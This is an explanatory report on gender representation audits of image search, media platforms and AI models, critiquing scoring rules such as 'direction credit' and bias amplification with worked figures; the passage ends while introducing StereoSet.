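# Credit for counter-stereotypical error in audits of gender representation

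## What a representation audit measures

A representation audit counts who appears in a role on a platform or in an AI model's output, and compares the count with a benchmark. In audits of gender, the roles are mostly occupations. Researchers search for pictures of an engineer or a nurse, or ask an image generator or a language model for one, and calculate what share of the people in the results are women. The worry behind these audits is that people learn from such portrayals who belongs in a job.

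An audit's conclusion can depend heavily on which figures it compares. *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Wojcik and colleagues, 2018), a Pew Research Center study and one of the larger audits, compared Google image searches for 105 common occupations with 2017 employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). For 57% of the jobs, the searches showed a smaller share of women than work in them. Overall, women made up 40% of the people pictured and 46% of the people employed. By these measures, image search was biased against women. But it also showed a more mixed working world than the real one, since only 21% of the searches were at least 80% male or at least 80% female, compared with 38% of the jobs in the workforce.

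The two verdicts, that women are under-represented and that the results are more diverse, overlap. In Lam and colleagues' job-by-job table, 19 jobs are at least 80% female, but only three searches returned results that were (model, dietitian and receptionist). The male end changed little, with about 21 jobs and 19 searches at least 80% male. So most of the extra mixing comes from men appearing in searches for women's jobs, and each of those men also lowers the share of women. For example, the search for "secretary" returned 74% women, compared with 95% in the workforce, which adds to both the under-representation of women and the diversity of the results.

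### From a list of jobs to a number

Auditors start from a list of occupations and discard much of it. Lam and colleagues began with BLS job titles, dropped those with fewer than 100,000 workers or no figure for women, and used search statistics to remove terms that few people look up. They then inspected the images for the remaining 239 terms and dropped more than half of those terms, mostly because the pictures did not reliably show the worker. Searches for "physical therapist", for instance, mainly returned patients.

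Auditors then collect the images or texts. For image search, they usually take the top 100 results. For a generative model, they repeat the same request many times. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, used 100 images per occupation and model, which gives each share a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four language models write short profiles of imaginary workers in 41 occupations, with up to 10,000 profiles per occupation and model.

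The auditor then needs a gender label for each person. Human coders or a trained classifier can assign one, and in the study by van der Linden and colleagues, the profiles generated by language models included one. The auditor computes the share of women among the people labelled and subtracts the share of women in the matching BLS category.

The match between an audited occupation and its reference category in labour data can be loose. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), an audit of language models, compares "scientist" with the whole BLS group of life, physical and social science occupations. For "cleaner", *Newer Is Not Fairer* considers two reference figures, 46% women and 29%, the figure for janitors, and the choice between them moves every gap by 17 points. Results also depend on whether the labour data are national or global. In *Automated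 Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the share of men in generated images of stereotypically male professions was about 12 points higher than in US labour data, but 8.5 points higher than in global data.

### What the labels leave out

Most of these audits sort people only into women and men. BLS tables have no other category, so auditors have no benchmark for the share of non-binary workers, as van der Linden and colleagues point out. Labels on pictures also record appearance, not gender identity. Some of the people pictured fit neither label. In one set of generated pictures in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), coders could not classify 6 of 92.

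Machine labelling adds errors that bear on the second Pew verdict. Lam and colleagues checked their classifier against human coders on 924 faces from the searches. It correctly classified 88% of all the faces and 90% of the men's. At that rate, a search that returned only men would appear to show about 10% women. The study presents plumbers and machinists as jobs that look more diverse in pictures than they are, with 9% and 11% women in the searches against 2% and 5% in the workforce. Labelling error alone could explain those differences. The classifier also mistook some women for men, so its errors made searches dominated by either gender look more balanced. These errors can hardly explain the result for mechanics, which was 24% women in the search against 2% in the workforce. The error rate probably varied between jobs, since many of the misclassified faces were small or blurred.

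A classifier that is less accurate for one gender than the other can shift the measured share of women in every occupation in the same direction. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) describes how a model might be 76% accurate overall but recognise 93% of men and only 60% of women. In a crowd with equal numbers of men and women, such a model would classify about one-third of the people as female.

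Counting women and men also doesn't capture the order in which they appear. In the Pew Research Center data, the results for "head cook" showed a slightly higher share of women than the profession has, but the top result was a man and the first woman appeared fifth.

### Two benchmarks and the terms for missing them

The labour benchmark is the share of women actually employed in an occupation. The parity benchmark is an equal split, 50:50, in every occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were 21.8% of American civil engineers in 2025. A search that shows 22 women among 100 civil engineers is therefore correct by the labour benchmark and 28 points short by the parity benchmark. A search that shows 50 is 28 points too high by the labour benchmark and correct by the parity one. (Some papers use "parity" for agreement with labour statistics, which is a different thing.)

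The table gives the terms for describing a result. The examples that name a job use figures from Lam and colleagues; the others are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Share of women shown minus share employed, in percentage points | Plumber: 9% shown, 2% employed, so +7 |
| Stereotype-reinforcing deviation | The job looks more dominated by its majority gender than it is | Chief executive: 10% shown, 28% employed, so −18 |
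| Counter-stereotypical deviation | More of the job's minority gender appear than work in it | Secretary: 74% shown, 95% employed, so −21 |
| Overshoot | A counter-stereotypical deviation that passes 50% and makes the minority gender the majority | Singer: 62% shown, 38% employed |
| Distance from parity | Absolute difference between the share shown and 50% | Secretary: 24 points in the search |
| Tilt | A shift toward one gender in all jobs, whatever their stereotype | Jobs with 20%, 50% and 80% women appear with 14%, 44% and 74% |
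| Exaggeration | Male-dominated jobs look more male, and female-dominated jobs more female | Jobs with 20% and 80% women appear with 10% and 90% |
| Direction credit | A scoring rule that counts counter-stereotypical deviations as positive and stereotype-reinforcing ones as negative | Secretary scores +21, chief executive −18 |

A negative deviation can either reinforce or counter a stereotype. Chief executives and secretaries both have negative deviations, but the first makes a male-dominated job look more male and the second makes a female-dominated job look less female. The Pew results look quite different when sorted by stereotype instead of by sign. Of the 105 deviations, 80 are counter-stereotypical, 24 are stereotype-reinforcing, and pharmacist's is zero. Twelve of the 80 are large enough to reverse the job's majority gender. Singer is the only male-majority job of the twelve, and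 it is shown as mostly female. The other eleven are female-majority jobs shown as mostly male, including bartender (57% women employed, 29% shown) and bill collector (71% employed, 20% shown).

One weakness of these definitions is that "stereotype" means whichever gender holds most of the jobs in an occupation, which may not be the gender people imagine. Many people probably picture a bill collector as a man. If so, search results full of men match their idea of the job but count as counter-stereotypical, because most bill collectors are women.

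Averages can hide exaggeration because opposite deviations cancel out, as the two ten-point deviations do in the invented example above. Auditors therefore plot the share of women shown against the share employed across the whole range of occupations and fit a curve. A curve that sits below the diagonal in the middle of the range indicates a tilt toward men, and a curve steeper than the diagonal indicates exaggeration. Van der Linden and colleagues report the two as separate numbers because a model can have either without the other.

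### The image-search audit of 2015

This way of separating tilt from exaggeration comes from earlier work on image search. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Three workers from Amazon's online task market labelled each image, and the researchers used the majority label. They then cut the list to 45 occupations. They dropped "firefighter" because the labellers reached majority agreement on only 64% of its images. Many showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers marked as male. They dropped "hairdresser" because its images showed both hairdressers and clients. They chose not to ask labellers which person was the hairdresser, because the answers might have reflected the labellers' own stereotypes.

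To test for exaggeration, the researchers compared two models that predict *p*, the share of women in the search results, from *w*, the share of women in the workforce. Both models predict the log-odds of *p*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). One uses *w* itself, which gives an S-shaped curve with the extremes pulled further out. The other uses the log-odds of *w*, which allows a straight line. The S-shaped curve fitted better, but not by much (p-value = 0.06), and the researchers reported only "some evidence" for a slight exaggeration.

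The evidence for a tilt toward men was stronger. In a job with 50% women, about 45% of the people in the results would be women, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. (The estimated odds ratio of 0.77 implies about 43.5%.) The two effects added up in male-dominated jobs, making them look more male than they are, and roughly cancelled out in female-dominated jobs.

Later studies also found that image searches underrepresent women. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) estimated that women make up 42% of the people shown for an evenly split job, and found little improvement since the earlier audit. The evidence on whether searches exaggerate stereotypes is less clear. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found stronger gender associations in Google Images than in Google News text across 2,986 social categories, but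 that comparison is between two media, not between images and the workforce. The Pew data point the other way. Of the 60 majority-male jobs, 40 had more women in the search results than in the workforce, whereas the 2015 curve predicts fewer. The search engine may have changed between 2013 and 2018, and the two studies used different lists of jobs. A classifier that mislabels one man in ten would also make male-dominated searches look more mixed, even if nothing else differed.

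Kay and colleagues also set out three designs for a search engine's results, including a stereotype model and a reality model. The stereotype model would keep or increase the exaggeration. Users might like it, since participants in the same paper's experiments rated results higher when they fitted the stereotype. But it could also give people a less accurate idea of who does a job and narrow their career plans. The reality model would match each search to the labour statistics. For most jobs this would be a small correction and would have little effect on how good the results seem.

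A balanced model would move every occupation to an equal split or closer to it. The authors expected users to rate such results lower at first, but thought the ratings might recover if people came to see the jobs as less gendered, provided the added pictures were as professional as the rest. The female construction workers in their results tended to be sexualised caricatures. Showing more of those would raise the share of women but do little to improve how people see women in construction.

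Van der Linden and colleagues declined to choose among the three benchmarks. It is harder to stay neutral when calling one system less biased than another, because the ranking can change with the benchmark. In the profiles they collected, Google's Gemini 2.5 made 78% of its engineers women, 63 points above the labour benchmark of 15%. That share is 28 points from an even split, while the real profession is 35 points from one. A model that copied the workforce exactly would have no deviation from the labour benchmark, but 85 of every 100 engineers it described would be men. It would be less biased than Gemini when measured against the workforce and more biased when measured against an even split.

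## The 2020 comparison of four platforms and its credit for breaking stereotypes

*Female librarians and male computer programmers?* (Singh, Chayko and colleagues, 2020) compared pictures of workers on four media platforms with the US workforce. Twitter's pictures matched the workforce most closely, but Twitter ranked last when the score gave credit for breaking stereotypes. With that credit, the *New York Times* website (NYTimes.com) ranked first and Wikipedia second, although Wikipedia showed a smaller share of women than the workforce in every job.

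The researchers chose four jobs with a large gender imbalance. Librarians and nurses are mostly women, while computer programmers and civil engineers are mostly men. The fourth platform was Shutterstock, a library of stock photographs.

Only Twitter and Shutterstock offered a search for images alone, so Singh and colleagues searched all four platforms through Microsoft's Bing. They restricted each search to one site and filtered the results for photographs that Bing classed as portraits. They downloaded up to 100 images per search in the summer of 2018 and again in the summer of 2019. Clarifai, a commercial image classifier, then labelled the person nearest the centre of each picture as a man or a woman, and the researchers kept only labels with a confidence score above 90. As a baseline, they also ran the searches on Bing without restricting them to a site.

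The table gives the percentage of women in the results, averaged over the two summers.

| Job | Workforce | Twitter | NYTimes.com | Wikipedia | Shutterstock | Bing, all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 79.0 | 69.5 | 45.5 | 24.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Nurse | 89.3 | 83.0 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| Computer programmer | 21.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 9.5 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Civil engineer | 14.6 | 14.5 | 39.1 | 2.5 | 27.0 | 14.5 |

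Twitter's share of women is within ten percentage points of the workforce's in all four jobs. NYTimes.com is fairly close to an even split for librarians and nurses, and its share of women among engineers is far higher than the profession's. Shutterstock shows a higher share of women than the workforce in every job except librarian. The strangest result is that three in four librarians in the Wikipedia results are men, although about four in five American librarians are women.

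### Three scores for the same pictures

The simplest score averages the deviations, ignoring their sign. Singh and colleagues reported two others, the signed average and the average with direction credit. The first and last rows below were calculated for this report from the published shares.

| Score, averaged over the four jobs | Twitter | NYTimes.com | Wikipedia | Shutterstock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
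| Mean absolute deviation from the workforce | 6.0 | 24.0 | 24.1 | 9.9 |
| Signed average deviation | −6.0 | −11.8 | −24.1 | +7.4 |
| Direction credit | +1.9 | +20.9 | +12.2 | +5.2 |
| Distance from parity (workforce: 33.1) | 31.3 | 14.5 | 33.6 | 27.9 |

By mean absolute deviation, NYTimes.com and Wikipedia are equally far from the workforce. The signed average makes NYTimes.com look only half as far off, because its surplus of women engineers cancels much of its shortage of women librarians and nurses.

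With direction credit, Singh and colleagues scored a deviation as positive if it went toward an equal split and negative otherwise, which changes the sign of some of these deviations. On NYTimes.com, women's share of nurses was 31.8 points lower than in the workforce, which counts as −31.8 in the signed average and +31.8 with direction credit. The site also underrepresented women among programmers, but that deviation stays at −6.3 because most programmers are already men.

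The researchers gave two reasons for the credit. First, they suggested that NYTimes.com might show fewer women in nursing because it wants to represent the genders more equally, which could also explain its extra women engineers. Second, in their view, stereotyped pictures discourage people from careers that might suit them, and they cited earlier research in which counter-stereotypical images reduced stereotyped attitudes.

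A score of this kind has some merit. For civil engineers, NYTimes.com differs from the workforce by 24.5 percentage points and Wikipedia by 12.1, so the plain deviation makes NYTimes.com twice as bad. But 39 of every 100 engineers on NYTimes.com were women, compared with two or three on Wikipedia. Anyone who worries that girls seldom see a woman engineer would want to rank NYTimes.com above Wikipedia, as direction credit does.

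It is easy to switch benchmarks by accident when describing such results. In a press release from Rutgers, the researchers' university, Schumann wrote that women were "overrepresented as librarians and nurses", especially on automated platforms such as Twitter. But Twitter showed a smaller share of women in both jobs than the workforce has. The statement is true only if the benchmark is an equal split, and by that benchmark women are even more overrepresented in the actual workforce than on Twitter.

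### How Wikipedia came second

The rule is flawed because it can reward a platform for underrepresenting women, as it does with Wikipedia. All four of Wikipedia's deviations are negative, and their average of −24.1 points is the largest shortage of women on any of the platforms. Yet direction credit adds 18.3 and 54.5 points for the shortages in nursing and librarianship, and subtracts only 11.7 and 12.1 for those among programmers and engineers. Wikipedia's average score is therefore +12.2, and the study places it with Shutterstock among the platforms "challenging stereotypes towards equal representation".

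The credit for librarians is much too large. Women make up 79% of librarians in the workforce and 24.5% on Wikipedia, a difference of 54.5 points. Yet Wikipedia is only 3.5 points closer to an equal split (25.5 points away, compared with 29), because it replaces a large majority of women with an almost equally large majority of men.

Averaged over the four jobs, the workforce is 33.1 points from an equal gender split and Wikipedia is 33.6. Wikipedia is therefore slightly less balanced than the workforce, even though it received 12 points of credit for moving toward balance.

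By the same check, again this text's calculation, the other three platforms are closer to an equal split than the workforce is. Twitter is closer by 1.9 points and Shutterstock by 5.2, exactly their credit under the rule. NYTimes.com is closer by 18.6 points, a little less than its credit of 20.9.

The two measures agree until a platform overshoots parity. If women hold *w* percent of a female-majority job and a platform shows a smaller share, *p* percent, the credit is *w* − *p*. The distance from parity falls by the same amount as long as *p* is at least 50. Below 50, each further point adds to the credit but takes the platform further from parity, so the credit exceeds the real improvement by twice the overshoot, or 2 × (50 − *p*). Wikipedia's credit for librarians is 54.5 points, of which 2 × 25.5 = 51 are excess and 3.5 are real improvement. NYTimes.com also overshoots on librarians,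 but by only 4.5 points.

The yearly figures for NYTimes.com are an even clearer example. In 2018, exactly 50% of its librarians were women, and the site received 29.5 points of credit for them. In 2019, the share fell to 41%, nine percentage points away from an equal split, but the site's credit for librarians rose to 37.5 points.

The rule gives absurd results at the extremes. Any platform with the same share of women in all four jobs scores +33.1, because showing fewer women gains as many points on the two female-majority jobs as it loses on the other two. A platform that showed no women at all would therefore score the same as one that showed an equal split in every job, and well above NYTimes.com. The highest possible score, +83.1, would go to a platform that showed only men as nurses and librarians and only women as programmers and engineers.

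Singh and colleagues noticed that Wikipedia showed too few women in all four jobs, but their interpretation doesn't fit their numbers. They wrote that Wikipedia has more pictures of men than of women for every occupation, and that this strengthens the expectation that women will be nurses and librarians. In fact, 71% of the nurses in the Wikipedia results were women. The librarians were mostly men, which would presumably weaken the expectation that librarians are women, if it had any effect.

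### Fewer women nurses or more women engineers

A platform that generally overrepresents men will tend to gain direction credit overall, because the share of women can fall much further in nursing than in engineering. The platform can lose at most 14.6 points on civil engineers, since it can't show fewer than zero women, but it can gain up to 89.3 on nurses.

It therefore matters where each platform's credit came from. The figures below, also calculated here, add up the points for each pair of jobs.

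| Source of credit (total points) | Twitter | NYTimes.com | Wikipedia | Shutterstock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians and nurses | +15.8 | +65.3 | +72.8 | −4.3 |
| Programmers and engineers | −8.3 | +18.2 | −23.8 | +25.2 |

Even NYTimes.com gets most of its credit for showing fewer women in jobs held mostly by women. Shutterstock is the only platform with a higher share of women than the workforce among both programmers and engineers, and it would rank first on those two jobs alone. It ranks third overall mainly because 98.5% of its nurses were women. It is debatable whether pictures of male nurses are worth as much as pictures of female engineers, but the rule counts the points equally without an argument for doing so.

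Research on the German-language Wikipedia supports the idea that Wikipedia's credit comes from a tilt toward men. Two related papers, *Measuring Gender Inequalities of German Professions on Wikipedia* (2017) and *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)* ("redirected from 'female journalist'", 2017), examined the pictures in its articles about professions. Of 906 images, 44.8% showed men, 12.4% showed women, and about a third showed nobody. According to the first paper, pictures of men dominated in both mostly male and mostly female professions.

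The gender of an article's title made a large difference to its images. German usually has separate masculine and feminine words for a profession. According to *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)*, articles with a masculine title had four times as many images of men as of women, while those with a feminine title had almost ten times as many images of women as of men. English has few such pairs, so this can't directly explain the American study's results, but it suggests that the pictures on Wikipedia can depend on something other than who does the job.

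Another possibility is that a Bing search for "librarian" on Wikipedia finds biographies as well as the article on librarians. Many notable librarians of past centuries were men, and Wikipedia has a lot of articles about such people. Singh and colleagues pointed to the site's contributors, citing an estimate that over 85% were men. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and none of them involves an effort to make librarianship look more balanced.

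### The conclusion about human curation

Singh and colleagues concluded from the scores that stereotypes are most likely to be challenged where people directly create and select content, and that highly algorithmic selection tended not to break them. They treated Twitter as mostly algorithmic because software ordered its enormous volume of posts largely by recency. They considered the other three platforms more human-curated, because volunteers check Wikipedia's articles and professionals presumably choose the pictures at the *New York Times* and Shutterstock. In the press release, Singh predicted, "More direct content curation will help counter gender stereotypes".

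The pattern appears to fit when overshoot earns credit, since the three platforms with more human selection are all further from the workforce figures than Twitter and have more direction credit. Without credit for overshoot, Wikipedia loses most of its credit. Measured by distance from parity, Twitter (31.3) does better than Wikipedia (33.6), but the other two human-curated platforms still do better than Twitter.

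A comparison with a single algorithmic platform is also weak evidence about algorithms in general. Twitter differed from the other sites in many ways besides its software. Its users were mostly amateurs, for instance, whereas the *New York Times* and Shutterstock publish the work of professionals. Singh and colleagues discussed this difference, but their data can't separate its effect from that of curation. They ranked the platforms by how much human effort they thought went into each, without measuring it.

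The use of Bing makes the argument even harder to sustain. Bing's algorithm selected and ordered all the pictures, so even for NYTimes.com the researchers saw an automatic selection from images that editors had published. The recency ordering that made Twitter "algorithmic" may have had little effect, because it governs what users see on Twitter, not what Bing returns. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't control how Bing chose the images or trace the cause of any one result. They relied on comparisons between sites, since they had collected all the images in the same way. That helps if Bing treats every site alike, which they had no way to check.

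The study's own baseline fits poorly with its conclusion. Bing's unrestricted results came from an automatic search of the whole web, and 39.5% of the programmers in them were women, more than on any of the four platforms. Under the same scoring rule, these results get 4.8 points, close to Shutterstock's 5.2 and well above Twitter's 1.9. Their mean absolute deviation from the workforce is 5.4 points, which is smaller than Twitter's. Human photographers and editors produced the pictures that Bing found, but they also produced the pictures on Twitter.

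Larger studies of the *New York Times* give little reason to think that its editors consistently counter stereotypes. *Visual Representation and Stereotypes in News Media* (Ash, Durante and colleagues, 2022) analysed online articles published by the newspaper and Fox News between 2000 and 2020. On average, women made up 29% of the faces in the newspaper's article images and 28% in Fox's. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) found more men than women in all four sections it studied (arts, food, travel and sport) at both outlets. In sport, 81.5% of the people in the newspaper's images were men.

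An overall tilt of this size could produce much of the credit NYTimes.com received for nurses and librarians, even if no one was trying to break a stereotype. But it can't explain why 39% of civil engineers were women, which remains the best evidence for the researchers' interpretation.

Ash and colleagues also searched the articles for nearly 9,000 job titles and estimated how much each title predicted the share of women in the accompanying images. They found that stereotypically female jobs had more women in their images than employment shares would predict. They measured how stereotypically female a job was by how many times more likely a woman is than a man to hold it. That ratio rises steeply in jobs held almost entirely by women, so the result mostly concerns those jobs, where the share of women in images was higher than a straight-line relation with employment would suggest. If this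 holds for the *New York Times* alone, it points in the opposite direction from Singh and colleagues' finding on nurses.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Ash and colleagues combined the newspaper with Fox News in their analysis of occupations, and the person pictured beside an article that mentions nurses may not be a nurse. Singh and colleagues had pictures more closely tied to each job, but far fewer of them.

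Ash and colleagues found that the people who produce the news affect its pictures. Articles by women in the *New York Times* were 5.6% more likely to carry a picture of a woman, and sections with a larger share of women editors had more women in their images. This supports the idea that human choices matter, but it also suggests that the direction of the effect depends on who is choosing, so "more human curation" may not reliably counter stereotypes.

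### Four jobs and two summers

Each score is an average of only four jobs, so one job can decide a ranking. Without librarians, Wikipedia's average credit falls from +12.2 to −1.8, and Wikipedia drops from second place to last. NYTimes.com (16.7) and Shutterstock (5.3) keep their order. The study also covers only jobs with a large imbalance, so it doesn't show how the platforms would portray jobs that are already fairly mixed, where overshoot is easiest.

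Labelling errors can make very unequal groups look more mixed, as in the Pew data. The credit rule then gives credit for those errors as counter-stereotypical deviations.

Clarifai's measured accuracy varies between studies. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested it on clear Instagram photographs of single faces, with 350 for each gender hashtag. Clarifai correctly labelled 95.1% of the pictures tagged as women and 98.3% of those tagged as men, according to figures reproduced in *Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025). *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested it in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities and found it 86% accurate, compared with over 99% for the classifiers from Amazon and Microsoft. In that test, Clarifai was 7.6 points less accurate for women than for men, and 19 points less accurate for darker-skinned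 women than for lighter-skinned men.

Because of this, a platform that copied the workforce exactly could earn credit without breaking any stereotypes. At the accuracy Quaresmini and Zanotti reported, Clarifai would classify 75.5% of the platform's librarians as women, along with 85.1% of its nurses, 21.5% of its programmers and 15.3% of its engineers. The platform would earn 2.2 points of credit, slightly more than Twitter's 1.9. At the accuracy Raji and colleagues measured, it would earn about 9 points, more than Shutterstock.

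The true effect was probably smaller than that second figure. Singh and colleagues discarded Clarifai's lower-confidence labels and tested the labelling by searching each platform for "woman" and "man". The results were usually within five percentage points of the expected 100% and 0%. The largest error was on Wikipedia, where 9% of the results for "woman" were labelled as men. This test may understate the error rate, since a search for "woman" is likely to return clearer pictures than a search for "civil engineer". Even so, labelling error could not plausibly make a group of librarians that was 79% women appear to be 24.5% women. It therefore can't plausibly explain the large deviations on Wikipedia and NYTimes.com, though it could explain the gap between Twitter and Shutterstock.

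That gap also changed between the two summers. Scored separately by year, Twitter's credit rose from −0.6 in 2018 to 4.3 in 2019. The share of women rose from 8% to 18% among its programmers and from 10% to 19% among its engineers. Twitter, which represented algorithmic selection, was therefore almost level in 2019 with Shutterstock, one of the three platforms representing human selection, which had a credit of 5.0.

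NYTimes.com moved in the opposite direction. The share of women fell from 47.6% to 30.6% among its civil engineers and from 19.2% to 10.6% among its programmers, and rose from 51% to 64% among its nurses. The site's credit dropped from 24.9 to 16.8, and its average distance from parity more than doubled, from 8.6 points to 20.5. Singh and colleagues noted the decline but described the trends as largely consistent. The four platforms did rank in the same order by direction credit in both years.

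Some of these swings may be due to small samples. The yearly shares for the other three platforms are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 images per search. The NYTimes.com shares for programmers and engineers are not, which suggests that those searches returned fewer usable images. For example, a share of 47.6% can't come from 100 images, but it could come from 10 women among 21 people, or 20 among 42. With about 45 images a year, chance alone could produce a 17-point fall.

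Other figures hardly changed. In both summers, women made up 71% of nurses on Wikipedia, and 74% of librarians and 34% of programmers on Shutterstock. Bing may have returned many of the same pictures both times, in which case the second summer added less evidence than a fresh sample would have.

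## Scoring rules that reward, ignore or penalise the direction of an error

The credit that Singh and colleagues gave for breaking stereotypes is one of several ways to turn a deviation into a score. Let *b* be the percentage of women who work in a job and *p* the percentage that a platform or model shows. Six rules cover most of the choices:

- Absolute deviation is |*p* − *b*|.
- Signed deviation is *p* − *b*.
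- Direction credit is *p* − *b* if most workers in the job are men, and *b* − *p* if most are women.
- Reduction in distance from parity is |*b* − 50| − |*p* − 50|.
- Capped credit is direction credit with an upper limit of |*b* − 50|, the amount a platform earns by reaching an even split.
- Weighted loss is |*p* − *b*| for a counter-stereotypical deviation and *k* × |*p* − *b*| for a stereotype-reinforcing one, with *k* greater than 1.

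The table applies the rules to a job with 20% women. The weight *k* is 3, an arbitrary choice.

| Rule | 10% shown | 35% shown | 50% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute deviation | 10 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Signed deviation | −10 | +15 | +30 | +60 |
| Direction credit | −10 | +15 | +30 | +60 |
| Reduction in distance from parity | −10 | +15 | +30 | 0 |
| Capped credit | −10 | +15 | +30 | +30 |
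| Weighted loss | 30 | 15 | 30 | 60 |

Lower is better for absolute deviation and weighted loss, and zero is best for signed deviation. For the other three, higher is better.

Suppose one gender makes up 20% of the workforce in an occupation. Every rule scores an output showing 10% as worse than an exact match. An output showing 35% is 15 points above the workforce share, which some rules penalise and others reward. At 80%, direction credit awards 60 points, twice as many as for an even split, although 80% is just as far from parity as 20% (30 points), with the genders swapped.

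### What a developer would do to score well

A developer can minimise absolute deviation by matching the gender proportions in a model's output to those of the workforce. If 35% of the engineers in the output are women, compared with 20% in the profession, the developer has to reduce the share of women to lower the deviation.

Direction credit keeps rising with the share of women, so its best result for this job is 100% women. The reduction in distance from parity is largest at 50% and then falls, so it gives no reason to overshoot. But shares equally far from 50% get the same score, so 35% and 65% both score +15. The score therefore can't distinguish a model with 80% women engineers from one with 20%, even if an auditor thinks the two have gone wrong in different ways.

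Capped credit gives the same score to every result from 50% to 100%. Because only results below 50% lose points, a developer whose results vary would aim well above an even split to be safe.

Under the weighted loss, matching the workforce is still the best result. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives a reason to weight errors unequally. Errors that continue a history of systemic harm can do more damage than errors with no such history. For example, when software labels too many women as cooking, the connotation is worse than when it labels too many men that way. How large *k* should be depends on which errors people experience as harmful.

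Unequal penalties move the developer's target slightly when results vary by chance. With *k* = 3, the developer minimises the expected penalty by choosing a target that leaves one sample in four below the workforce figure (in general, one in *k* + 1). In samples of 100 pictures with about 20% women, the share has a standard deviation of four points, so the developer would aim for roughly 23%. Even with *k* = 9, the target would be about 25%. A weighted loss therefore expresses a preference for erring on one side, which is much weaker than a preference for equal shares.

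### How averages hide opposite deviations

A signed average misses exaggeration when opposite deviations cancel, and direction credit can similarly miss a tilt towards one gender. Suppose a model shows 10% women in a job that is 20% women, and 70% women in a job that is 80% women. It underrepresents women by ten percentage points in both jobs, but its score falls by ten for the first and rises by ten for the second, so the average is zero.

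Absolute deviation avoids the cancelling because it drops the signs before averaging. But it doesn't distinguish a tilt from an exaggeration. This model scores 10, and so would one that showed 10% and 90%.

Direction credit also lets one large overshoot offset many smaller shortfalls. A model that depicts a job with 20% women as having 80% scores 60 points. It could show ten percentage points too few women in six other male-dominated jobs and still average zero. The same overshoot would offset only three such shortfalls under capped credit, and none if the score were the reduction in distance from parity.

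### Bias amplification, an older relative of direction credit

Machine-learning researchers had a similar measure before the four-platform study. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined software that identifies what people in a picture are doing and who is doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but the trained model labelled only 16% of the cooks in new pictures as men. The researchers called this bias amplification.

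To calculate amplification, they took the gender shown in more than half of the training pictures for each activity and subtracted its share in training from its share in the model's labels. They then averaged the differences over all activities. For cooking, that gender is women, whose share rose from 67% to 84%, so the amplification is 17 points. This measure is direction credit with the sign reversed and the training data as the benchmark.

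The measure therefore has the same problem with overshoot. A model that labelled every cook a man would have an amplification of −67 points for cooking, while a model that matched the training data would have an amplification of zero. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, however, adjusted the model's labels to keep each activity's gender ratio within five points of the training ratio, in either direction.

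Amplification also varied widely between activities. The mean across 212 activities was 5 points, but fewer than half of them (45.75%) showed any amplification. In contrast, the share of women among people "serving" rose from about 60% to 88%.

Wang and Russakovsky revised this measure, partly because they objected to how it identifies the stereotyped gender. In a second set of pictures that Zhao and colleagues used, men made up 71% of all the people but only 56% of those pictured with ovens. The pictures therefore associated ovens with women, but the original formula treated ovens as a male object because most of the people pictured with them were men. The model strengthened the association with women by cutting men's share of the people with ovens by ten points, and the formula counted this as a reduction in bias.

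The revised formula counts a gender and an object as associated if they appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Occupational audits involve a similar choice of baseline, though it matters less. In the Pew data, women were 46% of all workers, so a job with 48% women has a male majority but more women than average. Direction credit, as defined here, would reward a platform for showing a higher share of women in that job.

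A model's overall tendency to predict one gender too often can also be mistaken for bias amplification. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. They adjusted the model's threshold for labelling someone a man until the overall share of men was correct, and the measured amplification for objects fell from 4 points to 0.1.

The word "directional" in their title refers to two ways a model can go wrong, not to stereotypes. A person's gender can influence which object or activity the model predicts, or the object can influence which gender it predicts. In both cases, a positive score still means that the model strengthened an association, and a negative score means that it weakened one.

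Their most useful result for representation audits comes from FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences. A sentence about an unnamed worker has no correct pronoun, so the researchers had to choose a benchmark, and they scored the same outputs against several.

| Benchmark for the pronouns | Amplification when the model fills in the pronoun |
|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | +0.137 |
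| Equal use of "he", "she" and "they" | +0.091 |
| Use alongside the occupations in Wikipedia | +0.037 |
| US labour statistics | −0.125 |

The model's behaviour was identical in every row. It amplified gender associations when measured against an even split and weakened them when measured against the workforce. Wang and Russakovsky warned against reading the last row as evidence that the model was unbiased. The model favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the association in some occupations and weakened it in others, so the effects offset each other in the total. Wang and Russakovsky suggested reporting results for each pair of gender and occupation, since negative values for some pairs can hide strong amplification in others.

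### Tests with an ideal score of 50%

Two tests from 2020 measure whether a language model prefers stereotypes to their opposites. The first, *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), contains nearly 17,000 items about gender, professions, race and religion. Each item has three options: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that makes no sense. One item describes girls as more ___ than boys, with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish".

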